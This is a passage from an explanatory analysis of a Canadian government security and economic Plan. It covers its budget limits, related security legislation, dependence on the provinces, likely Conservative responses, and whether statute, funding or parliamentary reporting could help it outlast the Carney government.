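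The government is trying to do all this while restraining its budget. In the cover letter, Carney and his finance minister say that spending growth has fallen from more than 8 per cent a year to less than 2 per cent, that the civil service will shrink by 10 per cent, and that the operating budget will balance next year. The operating budget excludes what the government classes as capital investment, so buying ships and aircraft need not unbalance it. But it includes salaries, and much of the Plan depends on people such as intelligence analysts, trade officials and specialists who can judge whether a cloud contract is safe. If defence doubles its share of the economy while total spending barely grows, those staff will compete for money with every other government service.

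### Security law and the premiers

The government has committed to produce, within a year, "proposals" for modernising national security legislation. Either a discussion paper or a bill would meet that commitment. One likely subject is defence intelligence, which the Plan promises to strengthen.

The government introduced other security legislation well before the Plan. Bill C-22, which the public safety and justice ministers presented on 12 March, would give police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service new tools to investigate crime and threats to national security, according to Canadian Defence Review's *Canada introduces new tools for law enforcement to keep Canadians safe*. If the bill passes, it would be misleading to credit the Plan.

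The Liberals can probably pass whatever they propose. In a 2026 speech, Prime Minister Carney called his government "a majority government", so it no longer needs opposition votes to get a budget or a security bill through the House of Commons. Careful scrutiny in committee and in the Senate therefore matters more, especially for surveillance powers, which a later government would inherit.

The Plan relies heavily on the provinces, and a parliamentary majority in Ottawa does not bind them. They own most of the natural resources within their borders, run the hospitals that buy medicines, and in many cases own the electricity companies. Since 2023, Quebec has required ministerial approval before its public utility connects any new customer that needs five megawatts or more. A federal guarantee for a data centre there would be useless if the province decided to use the power for something else.

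The first ministers' meeting is supposed to improve coordination among these governments. It would achieve most if it settled practical matters, such as which projects get electricity first, who pays for emergency stocks of medicine, and how a provincial utility receives a secret warning about a cyberattack when none of its staff have security clearance. If the meeting takes place in 2027, the federal government may already have published most of the five policies, and the premiers would then be discussing how to carry out decisions they had not helped to make.

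### Political responses

Academics, former officials and think tanks have made most of the detailed criticisms of the Plan. Party leaders and premiers have had less to attack because, without budgets or new laws, it leaves no one worse off. Arguments will probably start with the follow-on policies, when an industry is left off the list or a province learns how much it is expected to pay.

The Conservatives' earlier positions give some idea of which parts they would keep. Pierre Poilievre mocked the Defence Industrial Strategy for its buzzwords and wanted less bureaucracy, which suggests he would dislike the Plan's general language and any new federal agencies. But he has called for a stronger military presence in the North, and in February 2025 he promised a permanent base in Iqaluit. A Conservative government would therefore probably continue the Arctic and defence spending. The federal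 stake in Cohere and the higher subsidy for Canadian-owned computing look more vulnerable because they require the government to choose which companies to support.

### Surviving a change of government

Three things could help the Plan outlast Carney: a statute, secure funding and regular reports to Parliament.

**The Plan has no statute behind it.** A future prime minister could drop it without a vote. Parliament could prevent this by passing a law that required a strategy every four years. Canada already has a model in the Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act of 2021, which requires the government to set emissions targets, publish plans and report on its progress. That Act was still in force when Carney ended the consumer carbon price in 2025, however. A statute can make a government explain itself at fixed intervals without making it keep a particular policy.

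**The Plan is funded only through separate programmes.** Parliament can vote money for the Compute Access Fund or for submarines, but the Plan has no budget line of its own. The compute money is also temporary. The 2024 strategy spread its $2 billion over five years from 2024–25, according to OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), and the Access Fund closes in March 2030. Signed contracts are more secure than budget promises because cancelling them usually costs money. Telesat's satellite contract is therefore safer than the 500 megawatts, whose terms the government has yet to settle.

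**No law requires ministers to report to Parliament on the Plan.** The nearest substitute is the committee of parliamentarians on national security, which has access to secret information and could choose to examine how the government is carrying out the Plan. The committee reports to the Prime Minister, who tables versions with the sensitive parts removed. An annual report on each of the eight Strategic Capabilities would be more useful if it showed what share Canada still bought from its largest foreign supplier and whether that share was falling. No government has volunteered such a report, perhaps because it would give the opposition something specific to criticise.

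The Plan could still have a lasting effect without any of these. Several of the bodies that came out of the 2004 policy outlived it, and the Defence Investment Agency could do the same, particularly if Parliament makes it a Crown corporation. An agency has contracts to fulfil, and its staff and clients will object if someone tries to close it.

The promise to update the Plan every four years is weaker than it appears, because the first update is not due until October 2030 and Canada must hold its next federal election by October 2029. If Carney's government leaves the work to the end of that period and loses the election, the update will fall to a government that did not make the promise.
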